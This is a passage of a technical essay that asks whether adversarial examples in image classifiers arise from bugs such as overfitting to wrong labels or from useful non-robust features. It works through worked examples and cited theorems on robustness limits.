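# Can adversarial examples come from bugs such as overfitting, and how much do such bugs matter in large neural networks?

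## What counts as a bug, a feature and overfitting

An adversarial example is an input altered so slightly that its true class stays the same, yet a trained classifier now gets it wrong. Researchers have mostly studied this in neural networks that classify images, where a person usually cannot see the alteration. The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2015). GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After the researchers shifted the photograph's pixel values by 0.007, the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

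There are roughly two kinds of explanation for this behaviour. One is that adversarial examples are bugs, meaning that training leaves the classifier with quirks that match no real pattern in the data, for instance because it has memorised chance details of its training sample. The other is that the classifier has learned features that predict the label but that tiny changes to the input can reverse. Much of the disagreement is about what "bug" and "feature" mean, so it helps to define them before looking at the evidence.

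### How researchers measure vulnerability

In this section, h is the classifier, x is an image, y is its true label and δ is the change an attacker makes. The perturbation budget ε is the largest size allowed for δ, and its meaning depends on the norm, which is the way size is measured. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so changing every one by 8/255 gives a δ of size about 0.03 in the L∞ norm but about 1.7 in the L2 norm.

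Two error rates follow, both taken over the distribution D from which the data come:

$$\text{natural error} = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[h(x)\neq y\right]$$

$$\text{adversarial error} = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[h(x+\delta)\neq y \text{ for some } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\right]$$

Adversarial error can never be the lower of the two, since making no change at all is always within budget.

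A norm only approximates whether a person would see a difference, so *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, a textbook by Petersen and Zech (2025), separately requires that the class stay the same. It counts x′ as an adversarial example for x only if the two are close together, a ground-truth classifier (in effect, a human) puts both in the same class, and h classifies x correctly and x′ incorrectly. The extra condition matters in practice because an image can be altered within a norm budget and still change class in people's eyes, as *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes. The tested model agreed with human labellers on 60% of the images that an automated attack produced and on 12% of those made by hand.

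Nobody can check every permitted δ, so attackers search. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote for the L∞ norm as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

Here L is the loss, which training minimises, and θ is the network's weights. For each pixel value, the gradient gives the direction that raises the loss. The attack repeatedly takes a step of size α in that direction, and after each step Π moves the result back into the permitted range if it falls outside. The panda took a single step of this kind. PGD can miss adversarial examples that exist, so an adversarial error measured with it is a lower bound. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and ended at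 very similar losses every time, which suggests that other attacks using gradients would not find much that PGD misses. They also used PGD as a defence in adversarial training, which replaces the training images with perturbed versions that maximise the loss, so that the network learns to resist them.

### Overfitting, and why it can look harmless

A classifier overfits when it fits accidental details of its training sample that do not hold in the distribution the sample came from. The clearest example is label noise, which means wrong labels, whether they arise by chance or from annotator error. A classifier that reproduces every training label, including the wrong ones, interpolates the data.

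Large neural networks can fit wrong training labels exactly and often still have low natural error, which theorists call benign overfitting. Statisticians used to expect that fitting noisy data exactly would ruin predictions on new data. An artificial classifier, h, shows how benign overfitting is possible. Suppose h follows the correct rule everywhere except inside a tiny ball around each wrongly labelled training image, where it gives the wrong label. It then fits every training label, but its natural error stays close to zero because a new image almost never lands inside a ball.

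Real networks do not contain neat balls, and their overfitting is not guaranteed to be benign. Petersen and Zech prove a bound on the gap between a network's error on its sample and its error on new data. The bound grows with the number of parameters at first and then stops growing, provided that the network's output cannot change too fast as the input changes. They warn that this condition may fail when the network is only just large enough to fit every label. In one of their exercises, a curve fitted with far more wave functions than data points can generalise badly, and in the next, rescaling the waves avoids the problem. So whether interpolation does harm depends on which of the many perfect fits the training method produces.

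The balls barely affect natural error because images rarely land in them, but an attacker can create an adversarial example whenever a ball lies within ε of an image.

### Two worlds

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that classifiers are vulnerable because they are sensitive to patterns that generalise well. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the same team's reply to its critics, described the dispute as a choice between two worlds. In World 1, an attack pushes the image in a direction unrelated to its class, and the classifier responds only because it is brittle. In World 2, the direction is related to class, so a perturbation that changes the classifier's answer from "dog" to "cat" contains a pattern associated with cats in the data, even if no person could see it.

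A linear classifier with two inputs, similar to the model Engstrom and colleagues use to sketch World 1, is enough to show the difference. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal chance. The coordinate x₁ is easy to see, and it equals y on 90% of images and −y on the rest. The coordinate x₂ is faint. The classifier predicts the sign of x₁ + 40x₂, and the attacker may move each coordinate by up to 0.1.

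In World 1, x₂ is noise between −0.01 and 0.01, unrelated to the label. On natural images 40x₂ never exceeds 0.4 in size, so x₁ determines every prediction and the unjustified weight of 40 causes no errors. Shifting x₂ by 0.1 changes the score by 4, which is enough to make every correct prediction wrong.

In World 2, x₂ equals 0.05y on 95% of images and −0.05y on the rest, and its errors are independent of those in x₁. The faint coordinate x₂ now predicts the label better than x₁ does, so the classifier relies on it. This classifier is Bayes-optimal, meaning that it has the lowest natural error the distribution allows. The same shift of 0.1 changes x₂ from 0.05 to −0.05, the value it has on most images of the other class.

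| | Natural error | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|
| World 1, classifier uses x₂ | 10% | 100% |
| World 1, classifier ignores x₂ | 10% | 10% |
| World 2, classifier uses x₂ | 5% | 100% |
| World 2, classifier ignores x₂ | 10% | 10% |

Both classifiers that use x₂ look equally vulnerable to attack. Dropping x₂ doesn't increase the natural error in World 1, but it doubles the error in World 2, so a training method that rewards only accuracy will never drop it there. If the weight of 40 came from overfitting, more data should shrink it, whereas in World 2 more data would only add evidence that x₂ is useful.

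### What the formal definition lets through

Ilyas and colleagues put this into mathematics. A feature is any function f from images to numbers, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. It is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\cdot f(x)\right]\ge\rho$$

It is γ-robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation of each image:

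$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\right]\ge\gamma$$

A useful non-robust feature has usefulness clearly above zero but is not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0, so an attacker can make it point, on average, to the wrong class.

*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) shows that a linear feature's robust usefulness equals its ordinary usefulness minus a penalty proportional to the perturbation budget ε. For a single coordinate in the L∞ norm, the penalty is ε divided by the coordinate's standard deviation. In World 2 above, x₂ has usefulness 0.9 and robust usefulness 0.9 − 0.1/0.05 = −1.1, while x₁ has usefulness 0.8 and robust usefulness 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. As expected, x₂ is more useful than x₁ but is not robust.

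Goh also found a flaw in the definition: a mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one can qualify as useful and non-robust. For example, the World 1 classifier's whole score, x₁ + 40x₂, treated as a single feature, has a usefulness of about 0.78 and a robust usefulness of about −3.2, so a plain bug passes the formal test for a useful non-robust feature. Ilyas and colleagues concede this in a remark, but reply that their experiments are stricter than their definition. If such mixtures were the only useful non-robust features, a new classifier trained on attacked images under the wrong labels would fail on ordinary images. That seems a fair answer, but it makes the argument depend more on the experiments than on the definition.

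Nakkiran (2019) makes a broader objection in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He defines a bug as an aberration in the classifier that is not an intrinsic property of the data distribution. He considers the definition of non-robust features vacuous because every distribution has them. For any robust feature f, there is a non-robust feature f′ that agrees with it on all the natural data. For example, f′ could equal f on every natural image but have the opposite sign on slightly altered images that no camera would produce. The two are equally useful on natural data, but an attack reverses only f′. Knowing that a distribution has non-robust features in this sense therefore reveals nothing about it, and the important question is which functions a given kind of model tends to learn.

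Nakkiran knew of no satisfactory replacement, and Goh called finding one an open problem. The idea is still usable under a looser reading, in which a useful non-robust feature is a pattern that predicts the label on new data and whose correlation with the label can be reversed by a small perturbation. Experiments must then determine whether a particular attack exploits such a pattern.

### Bugs that are not overfitting

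A classifier can have a bug without overfitting, though people often use the two words as if they meant the same thing. In an example from Petersen and Zech, all the data lie on a line segment in a larger space, and the label depends only on which half of the segment a point is in. Any flat boundary that crosses the segment at its midpoint classifies every data point correctly, however steeply it tilts. If a linear classifier has a weight of 1 along the segment and 20 across it, its boundary runs almost parallel to the segment. A sideways push of only about 0.05 then moves a point at distance 1 from the midpoint across that boundary, although the true boundary is 1 unit away.

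This classifier has zero natural error, and it has not memorised accidental patterns or fitted wrong labels. More data of the same kind would not help, because it would all lie on the segment. The fault is a poor bias in the training method, which made it choose a tilted boundary over an upright one. This is still a bug, because the sideways direction predicts nothing.

Goodfellow and colleagues doubted early on that overfitting was the main cause of adversarial examples, and pointed instead to linear behaviour in spaces with many dimensions. If an input has n coordinates and the weights have average size m, an attacker who can change each coordinate by at most ε (an L∞ budget of ε) can shift a linear score by εmn, which grows with n. They trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error was 1.6% on natural images, but rose to 99% under attack with a budget of 0.25,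 on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. A model with such low capacity and such a low natural error is unlikely to have overfitted. These results don't show whether the attack exploited a bug or a useful feature, though.

### Three claims that people run together

Whether bugs can cause adversarial examples, whether bugs cause most of them, and whether fixing the bugs would eliminate adversarial examples are three separate questions.

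One sound example is enough to show that bugs can cause adversarial examples, and several exist. Nakkiran built one from black and white squares, in which ordinary training misses a robust classifier. Whether bugs cause most adversarial examples is a question about real networks and real data, and the answer depends partly on the attack used. Nakkiran thought that PGD mostly finds features, but that bugs are abundant for an attacker who searches for them, as he did with an attack designed not to transfer to other models. He concluded that some adversarial examples are bugs and others are features.

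The claim that fixing bugs would remove adversarial examples is by far the hardest to support, and it does not follow even if most adversarial examples are bugs. Adversarial error counts an image as an error if any perturbation within the budget fools the model. Suppose nine in ten of the successful perturbations of every image exploit bugs, and a better training method eliminates all of those. An attacker can still use the remaining tenth, so adversarial error stays the same.

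Ilyas and colleagues set out to deny this last claim. They allowed for other causes in a footnote, but many readers took the paper's title to mean that adversarial examples are never bugs. In the reply, Engstrom and colleagues said they had never meant to claim that "Adversarial examples cannot be bugs", and added that earlier work had proved that overfitting to a finite sample can produce adversarial examples. Their thesis was that fixing bugs will not be enough as long as models also rely on useful features that an attacker can flip.

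## Constructed problems where a robust classifier exists and training misses it

Nobody can write down the distribution that a dataset of photographs comes from. When a classifier trained on the photographs is vulnerable, it is therefore hard to say whether training went wrong or whether every accurate classifier for them would be vulnerable too. Researchers get around this by building a problem from a known formula, showing that an accurate and robust classifier for it exists, and then checking whether ordinary training produces one. If it doesn't, the vulnerability was not an unavoidable result of the data.

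### Black and white squares

Nakkiran's adversarial squares problem is about as easy as image classification gets. Each image is a 32 by 32 colour image, stored as 3,072 numbers, and is either all white (every number +1) or all black (every number −1). Nakkiran then shifts each number by a separate random amount between −0.1 and 0.1 and gives 10% of the images the wrong label.

A linear classifier that looks only at average brightness gets the colour right on every image. It is also robust, because every pixel value in a white image is at least 0.9, so an attacker who changes each value by less than 0.9 cannot push the average below zero. Its predictions don't match the 10% of labels that are wrong, but no classifier could do better on new images, because a new image contains no information about whether its label is wrong.

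Nakkiran trained a ResNet18, a standard image network with 18 layers, on 10,000 images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. Roughly 1,000 labels were wrong, so the network must have memorised nearly all of the wrong ones. Changing each pixel value by 0.01 could then flip its answer on almost every test image, although the brightness classifier withstands changes 90 times larger. The network was still robust after the first epoch (one pass through the training images) but lost that robustness over the remaining 19.

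This requires both wrong labels and pixel noise. Without wrong labels, the brightness rule fits the whole training set, so training doesn't push the network away from it. Without pixel noise, all white images are identical, so a network of any size must give them all the same label and can't memorise the wrong ones. Nakkiran's intuition is that fitting the wrong labels takes a network with a high Lipschitz constant, which means that its output can change a lot when its input changes slightly.

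Any two white images differ by at most 0.2 in each pixel value. If a classifier has memorised one white image as "black", an attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 0.2 can turn any other white image into that one. So every classifier that fits all the labels is vulnerable at 0.2 as long as the training set contains a mislabelled image of each colour. But the ResNet18 failed at 0.01, which is 20 times smaller, so this argument explains only part of its vulnerability.

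### The linear version by hand

A linear classifier is simple enough that we can calculate how memorising can do so much harm. Suppose there are 1,000 training images and 100 of them have wrong labels. We start with the brightness classifier, which puts a weight of 1/3,072 on every pixel value. Its score is about +1 for a white image and −1 for a black one.

To fit a white image labelled "black", the classifier has to lower that image's score by more than 1 while leaving the other images' scores roughly alone. It can do this by subtracting a multiple of the image's own noise pattern from the weights. Call this pattern u, after removing its average brightness so that it doesn't interfere with the real signal. A number drawn evenly from −0.1 to 0.1 has a mean square of 0.1²/3, so the squared length of the pattern is

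$$\|u\|^2\approx 3072\times\frac{0.1^2}{3}=10.24$$

The all-white pattern, which consists of 3,072 ones, has a squared length of 3,072. The noise pattern therefore needs a weight of 3,072/10.24 = 300 times the weight on brightness just to cancel the effect of brightness on this image, and slightly more to flip its label. With all 100 wrong labels included, the weights are

$$w=\frac{1}{3072}\left(\mathbf{1}+300\sum_{j=1}^{100}s_j u_j\right)$$

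where **1** is the all-white pattern and s_j is −1 for a white image labelled "black" and +1 for a black image labelled "white". (The memorised patterns overlap a little, so an exact fit needs a slightly different multiple for each image, but all of them stay near 300.)

This classifier is accurate on new images. The noise in a new image is unrelated to the 100 memorised patterns, so their contributions to the image's score mostly cancel, leaving a shift with a standard deviation of only about 0.18. The classifier gets the colour wrong only if the score shifts by 1 towards the wrong colour. That is more than five standard deviations, and it happens for fewer than one image in 50 million.

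An attacker can choose the direction of each pixel's shift so that the effects on the score add up instead of cancelling. As in the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, shifting every pixel value by δ can then change the score by δ times the sum of the absolute weights. For the brightness classifier this sum is 1, so δ has to be about 1 to reach the boundary. In the memorising classifier, the 100 noise values at a typical pixel sum to about 0.46 in absolute size. Multiplying by 300 gives a sum of absolute weights of about 138, so a shift of about 1/138, or 0.007, reaches the boundary.

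Memorising just one wrongly labelled image brings the sum of the absolute weights to about 15, which cuts the distance to the boundary from 1 to 0.067. The other 99 wrong labels reduce the distance by a further factor of only about nine, because the sum grows with the square root of the number of wrong labels.

Removing the average brightness from each pattern matters because each pattern is, by chance, slightly brighter or darker than neutral. After multiplication by 300, the combined offsets from 100 patterns would typically shift the score of every white image by about 3, which is larger than the true signal of 1. Memorisation is harmless for natural error only if the classifier memorises along directions in which ordinary images have very small components.

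The 0.007 is close to the 0.01 that Nakkiran measured partly by luck, since he used ten times as many images and a nonlinear network. A linear classifier has one set of weights for the whole input space, so whatever it memorises affects its output on every image. A network could in principle confine the effect of each wrong label to a tiny ball, as in benign overfitting, but the ResNet18 evidently did not, since its predictions on almost all test images flipped so easily.

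### Concentric spheres

Training can also miss a robust classifier when every label is correct. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) uses points in 500 dimensions that lie on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. The task is to identify which sphere a point is on. Comparing the point's distance from the centre with 1.15 classifies every point correctly.

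A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million distinct points, made no errors on 20 million fresh points. The attack ran PGD but moved the point back onto its own sphere after every step, so its true class could not change. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average L2 distance of 0.18. This is much shorter than the distance between the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere, which was 1.25.

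The figure of 0.18 is not comparable with an ordinary perturbation budget, because an ordinary attacker may also leave the sphere. Such an attacker can cross even the ideal boundary by moving 0.15 straight outwards, into a region that belongs to neither class. The network is worse than the ideal classifier because it makes mistakes on the spheres themselves, where the ideal classifier makes none.

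Errors can be this rare and still lie close to nearly every point, and a smaller network that Gilmer and colleagues built for the purpose shows how. Its hidden units square their inputs, so its boundary is always an ellipsoid:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500}\alpha_i z_i^2=1$$

Here the z's are the coordinates of the point after a rotation, and the α's are coefficients that depend on the learned weights. The network classifies every point correctly exactly when all 500 coefficients lie between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. After training on one million points, the network made no errors on 20 million test points, and its estimated error rate was at most one in 100 billion. Yet more than 300 coefficients were outside the permitted range.

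The wrong coefficients don't cause an error on a typical point because its length is spread almost evenly over the 500 directions. The sum is then close to the average of the coefficients, and those that are too large offset those that are too small. An attacker moves the point towards the directions where the coefficients are too large. If one coefficient is 1.1, the point on the inner sphere that lies along the corresponding direction gives a sum of 1.1, and the network classifies it as being on the outer sphere.

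When Gilmer and colleagues trained the small network on more data, using 50 million points as they had with the larger one, every coefficient ended up in range and no adversarial examples remained. In another run, they started the small network at a perfect solution and continued training. The average loss on test points kept falling, but adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps. Greater confidence on typical points lowers the average loss, and training increased that confidence even though the network then got some rare points wrong.

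Gilmer and colleagues themselves did not blame a flaw in the networks. They proved that any classifier with a given error rate on the inner sphere must have errors close to most points, however it arranges them. If μ is the error rate and n the number of dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error can be at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. In 500 dimensions this gives roughly 0.10 for an error rate of 1%, and 0.23 for an error rate of one in ten million. Making the classifier 100,000 times more accurate barely more than doubles the distance. The networks they trained came close to this limit, including one with eight layers and 29 million parameters.

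The theorem is correct, but it doesn't explain why any error remains. A perfect classifier exists, and the small network reached it with enough data, so by the standard of this section training failed. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another successful method, which uses a graph linking every pair of points closer than a threshold slightly above √2, the typical distance between two random points on the inner sphere. Almost all the inner points are linked to each other, while the outer points, typically about 1.84 apart, stay isolated. A feature built from this graph gives a nearly perfect classifier even under attack.

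It is less clear whether the networks' mistakes are bugs in the stricter sense. Gilmer and colleagues calculated that in 2,000 dimensions a classifier can ignore 62% of the coordinates, add up the squares of the rest, and still have an estimated error rate of about one in 100 trillion. That partial sum resembles a useful non-robust feature, because it predicts the label but an attacker can reverse the prediction by moving some of the point's length into or out of the ignored coordinates. Unlike in the World 2 example, a classifier can give up this feature without losing accuracy, since the full sum of squares is robust and more accurate.

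### Faces and digits with a known optimum

In *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, Richardson and Weiss (2020) built datasets that were more realistic than squares and spheres, but for which they could still calculate the Bayes-optimal classifier. They started from real images in two classes, such as smiling and unsmiling faces from the CelebA collection of celebrity photographs, and fitted a mixture of factor analysers to each class. This statistical model covers a curved surface with many flat patches and adds a little noise around each patch. They then drew all the training and test images from the two fitted models.

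The new images are somewhat blurry but recognisable. The model gives the probability of any image under either class, so the optimal classifier picks the class under which the image is more probable. Richardson and Weiss made 12 datasets of faces this way, and three of handwritten digits from MNIST. The optimal classifier was close to 100% accurate on all of them.

Whether this optimum is robust depends on how the two classes spread out. For example, it is not robust if the data are one-dimensional and both classes are normally distributed around 0, class A with standard deviation 0.01 and class B with standard deviation 1. The two densities are equal at about 0.03 from the centre, so the optimal classifier labels values inside that distance A and values outside it B. It classifies about 99.8% of class A and 97.6% of class B correctly, but class A is so narrow that a shift of at most about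 0.03 moves any correctly classified member across the boundary.

Richardson and Weiss proved that the same thing happens with images. If one class has almost no variation in some direction and the other class does vary in it, nearly every image in the first class lies very close to the optimal boundary. If all the patches that make up the two classes' surfaces have equally small noise around them and equally large variation within them, the optimal rule picks the class whose surface is nearer. Moving an image a given distance changes its distance to either surface by at most that amount. So if the surfaces are at least d apart, the classifier withstands any L2 perturbation smaller than d/2.

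Neither result involves the number of pixels. Richardson and Weiss conclude that high dimensionality is neither necessary nor sufficient for vulnerability, although Goodfellow and colleagues had pointed to its effect on linear classifiers. In a deliberately crude test with 49,152 pixel values per image, each class consisted of noisy copies of a single face. The optimal boundary, a flat plane halfway between the two faces, was robust, but a trained network was still vulnerable.

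The main experiments used noise that was made equal by hand, so that the optimal classifier would be robust. Fooling it took an average L2 change of around 3, which visibly altered the faces. For comparison, other versions had one very noisy extra component in each class. On the male and female faces, this cut the average change needed to fool the optimal classifier from 3.3 to 0.9, and changes below 1.5 were almost impossible to see.

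They then trained three kinds of classifier on the datasets with a robust optimum: a convolutional neural network (CNN), the usual network for images at the time, and two kinds of support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary with the widest gap between the classes. A linear SVM can only draw a flat boundary. An SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel can draw a curved one, because it compares a new image with stored training images and the influence of each stored image fades with distance. The table gives the average L2 change that an attack needed on four of the datasets.

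| Task | Optimal classifier | CNN | Linear SVM | RBF SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling or not | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Eyeglasses or not | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
| Heavy make-up or not | 3.07 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.36 |
| Digit 0 or digit 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |

The CNN was at least 98% accurate on all 15 datasets but less robust than the optimum on every one. The gap was much wider for faces than for digits. Changing the network's width or depth did not close the gap, nor did training it longer or on up to a million images. By contrast, more data eliminated the problem for the quadratic network on the spheres. Adversarial training helped, but the only setting that produced a robust CNN also reduced its accuracy well below that of the RBF SVM.

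The RBF SVM learned a fairly robust boundary from the same images, so the training data must have contained enough information to find one. Training for a wide margin isn't sufficient by itself, because the linear SVM does that too and was the most vulnerable of all. The optimal boundary is curved, and the linear SVM's flat boundary can only approximate it.

There are two reasons to be careful with the SVM results. The RBF SVM was less accurate than the CNN on several of the face datasets, falling to 86% for brown hair, although it matched the CNN's 100% on eyeglasses and on all the digits. More importantly, an attack gives only an upper limit on the distance to the boundary. The attack on the RBF SVM failed on 4% to 26% of the images, depending on the dataset, and the averages cover only successful attacks. The influence of stored images fades with distance, which could make the gradients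 too small to guide the attack, so the true distances may be shorter. Richardson and Weiss repeated some of the measurements with a stronger attack and got similar values, so a weak attack is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the SVM and the CNN.

### How far apart natural classes are

These cases show that ordinary training can miss a robust classifier, with or without wrong labels, but not that a robust classifier exists for natural photographs. Richardson and Weiss equalised the noise themselves, and nobody knows whether real faces have equal noise.

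They did offer some evidence that the synthetic faces resemble real ones. CNNs trained only on the synthetic faces were on average just 5 percentage points less accurate on real photographs than CNNs trained on real ones. When they trained on real CelebA photographs, the RBF SVM was again the hardest to fool. The same held for pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, but there the RBF SVM was on average 7% less accurate than the CNN. On real data, this comparison therefore cannot show whether the CNN was easier to fool because its training failed or because greater accuracy came at the expense of robustness.

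Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured more directly how far apart the classes are in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. For each training image in four datasets, they found the nearest training image with a different label, measuring distance in the L∞ norm with pixel values from 0 to 1. The datasets include SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, a subset of the large ImageNet collection.

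| Dataset | Usual perturbation budget | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The values for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few images that were extremely noisy or that appeared twice with different labels. In every row the distance is more than twice the budget, so an attacker can't change two images from different classes into the same image. The distances from test images to training images of other classes are slightly larger.

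Yang and colleagues proved that this kind of separation guarantees that a perfect robust classifier exists. If any two possible images from different classes are at least 2r apart, the classifier can assign each input to the class that has the nearest possible image. When an attacker moves an image by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so the answer stays the same. They also built neural networks that were both accurate and robust on some of these datasets, which showed that networks can represent such a classifier.

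This rules out one simple explanation of vulnerability, that the classes in these datasets are so close together that a small perturbation can turn an image of one class into an image of another. It is much weaker evidence that training could have done better, because the theorem is about all the images a class could produce and the measurements cover only those in the dataset. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that closer pairs must at least be rare, because none appeared in the test sets.

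A bigger problem is that the L∞ distance depends only on the pixel value that differs most. Two different photographs will nearly always have some pixel value that differs by a fifth of the range, even if both show cats. So the separation has little to do with cats and dogs in particular, and distinct photographs with random labels would probably pass the same test. The classifier in the proof also needs to know every possible image of every class in advance. With a finite training set, the closest approximation is to copy the label of the nearest training image, and Yang and colleagues note that this is a different classifier. If nobody could learn the robust classifier from the available data, its existence would not make a trained classifier's vulnerability a bug in any practical sense.

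### Theorems that no classifier can be robust

Several groups have proved results in the opposite direction. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, treat an image with n pixel values between 0 and 1 as a point in an n-dimensional cube. In a cube with many dimensions, almost all of the volume lies close to any region that fills half of it. Now take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. The rest of the cube is at least half, so nearly every point is close to an input that the classifier puts in some other class. For a random image from the class, the probability that the classifier either gets it wrong already or changes its answer within an L2 distance of ε is at least

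$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

U is the highest probability density that the class reaches in the cube. If the class is spread evenly over the cube, U is 1, and perturbations of size at most ε = 1 are enough to fool any classifier on more than 99.9% of images. This is a very small change, since the cube's diagonal is about 55 for CIFAR-10-sized images.

The guarantee depends on U, however, which must be enormous for photographs. Suppose a class uses only half of the range of each of the 3,072 pixel values and is spread evenly within that half. Then U is 2 to the power 3,072, a number with 925 digits, and the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 18, a third of the diagonal. Real photographs are far more concentrated, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. Shafahi and colleagues agree that a highly concentrated class can be relatively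 safe. They suggest adding a little random noise to each image so that the class fills some volume and the theorem applies, but the density would still be extremely high.

The formula is also weak for the L∞ norm. At the common perturbation size of 8/255, it gives a negative number and so guarantees nothing, even for a class spread evenly over the cube. A tighter version can give a stronger guarantee when a class takes up a very small part of the cube.

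*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) tests whether concentrating classes in small regions of a 100-dimensional sphere allows a robust classifier. When one class sat in a small region and the other filled the rest of the sphere, a perturbation of 0.1 could push every point of the small class across the boundary. When both classes were concentrated, a quite robust classifier existed. Concentrating only one class is therefore not enough for robustness, which fits Richardson and Weiss's finding about a thin class next to a broad one.

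Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, replace the assumption about density with the assumption that a smooth function generates each image from d random numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution. "Smooth" here means that moving the random numbers by one unit never moves the image by more than L. If no class makes up more than half of the data, then at least 80% of images have a perturbation no larger than 2L that changes the classifier's answer. For images scaled to have a typical length of √d, this perturbation is relatively small whenever d is large and L is not.

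Their theorem applies to any way of sorting images into classes, including the way people do it. Fawzi and colleagues draw the consequence themselves. If human vision really is robust to small perturbations, then a smooth function of very many random numbers cannot be what generates natural images. The same reasoning limits what any theorem of this type could establish. At a budget so small that people's answers stay the same, people are themselves an example of a robust classifier, so one of the theorem's assumptions has to be false for natural images. (At larger budgets, some of the perturbations in these theorems may change the true class.)

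Fawzi and colleagues also calculated their bound for real datasets, training an image generator on each one that takes 100 random numbers as input. On CIFAR-10, the bound implies that for a quarter of the images, any classifier must change its answer within an L2 distance of 10% of the image's L2 norm. An ordinary trained network changed its answer within 0.02%, and an adversarially trained network within 0.2%. On SVHN, the bound was 36%, compared with 1.4% for the most robust network they tested. These networks therefore fall short of the theoretical limit by a factor of about 25 to 500. The limit may be unattainable, since Fawzi and colleagues think their estimate of the generator's smoothness makes it too high.

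Gilmer and colleagues found a similar gap when they tested whether their theorem about spheres carried over to MNIST. They constructed a set of inputs that contained 1% of the digits but lay at an average distance of 6.59 from a random digit. A classifier that erred only on this set would have a 1% error rate and be very hard to attack. The CNN they trained had an error rate of 0.7%, but its nearest errors were on average only 1.3 away. Its errors were therefore much closer than its error rate required, whereas the errors of the networks trained on spheres were about as far away as their error rate allowed.

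Shafahi and colleagues tested whether the data or the training limits robustness. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing every pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that this leaves the problem exactly as hard as before. Doubling each side of the image doubles its L2 length, and the best possible classifier then withstands perturbations exactly twice as large. Yet classifiers trained in the ordinary way became more vulnerable as the images grew. Shafahi and colleagues attributed this to the weakness of the training process, since the enlarged images contain nothing new. With adversarial training, robustness doubled when the sides of the image doubled, in line with their theorem.

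The same experiments suggest that the limit on robustness may be lower for photographs than for digits. The digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have 3,136 pixel values, close to the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 photograph, and both datasets have ten classes. Yet the CIFAR-10 classifiers were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the data, because photographs vary more than digits and are less concentrated. That is plausible, but nobody has calculated the exact limit for CIFAR-10, and adversarial training on photographs could be falling short of it for reasons that don't arise with digits.

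## Why fitting wrong labels makes a classifier vulnerable

Part of the argument about the adversarial squares applies to any classifier that fits a wrong label. If a training image z shows a cat but the classifier calls it "dog", an attacker can turn any cat image within the perturbation budget ε of z into z. The adversarial error is therefore at least the probability that a new image lies within ε of a training image that has the same true class but whose wrong label the classifier has fit.

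This argument uses only the classifier's answer at z, so it holds no matter how small the misclassified region around z is. The harm depends on how much of the data lies within ε of a mislabelled image.

### With unlimited data, mistakes are everywhere

Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018) proved in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* that the mistakes of a classifier that fits every training label can become dense as the training set grows. This means that for any distance, however small, enough data will put every input within that distance of a point where the classifier disagrees with the Bayes-optimal one. The theorem assumes that the data can fall anywhere in some bounded region, that every input has some chance of getting a wrong label, and that the classifier's natural error still approaches the lowest possible value. The paper also constructs classifiers that fit every label and whose natural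 error approaches that value.

The proof covers the region with finitely many small balls. Each ball has some chance of receiving a mislabelled training point, so with enough data every ball contains one. The classifier is wrong at that point because it fits every label.

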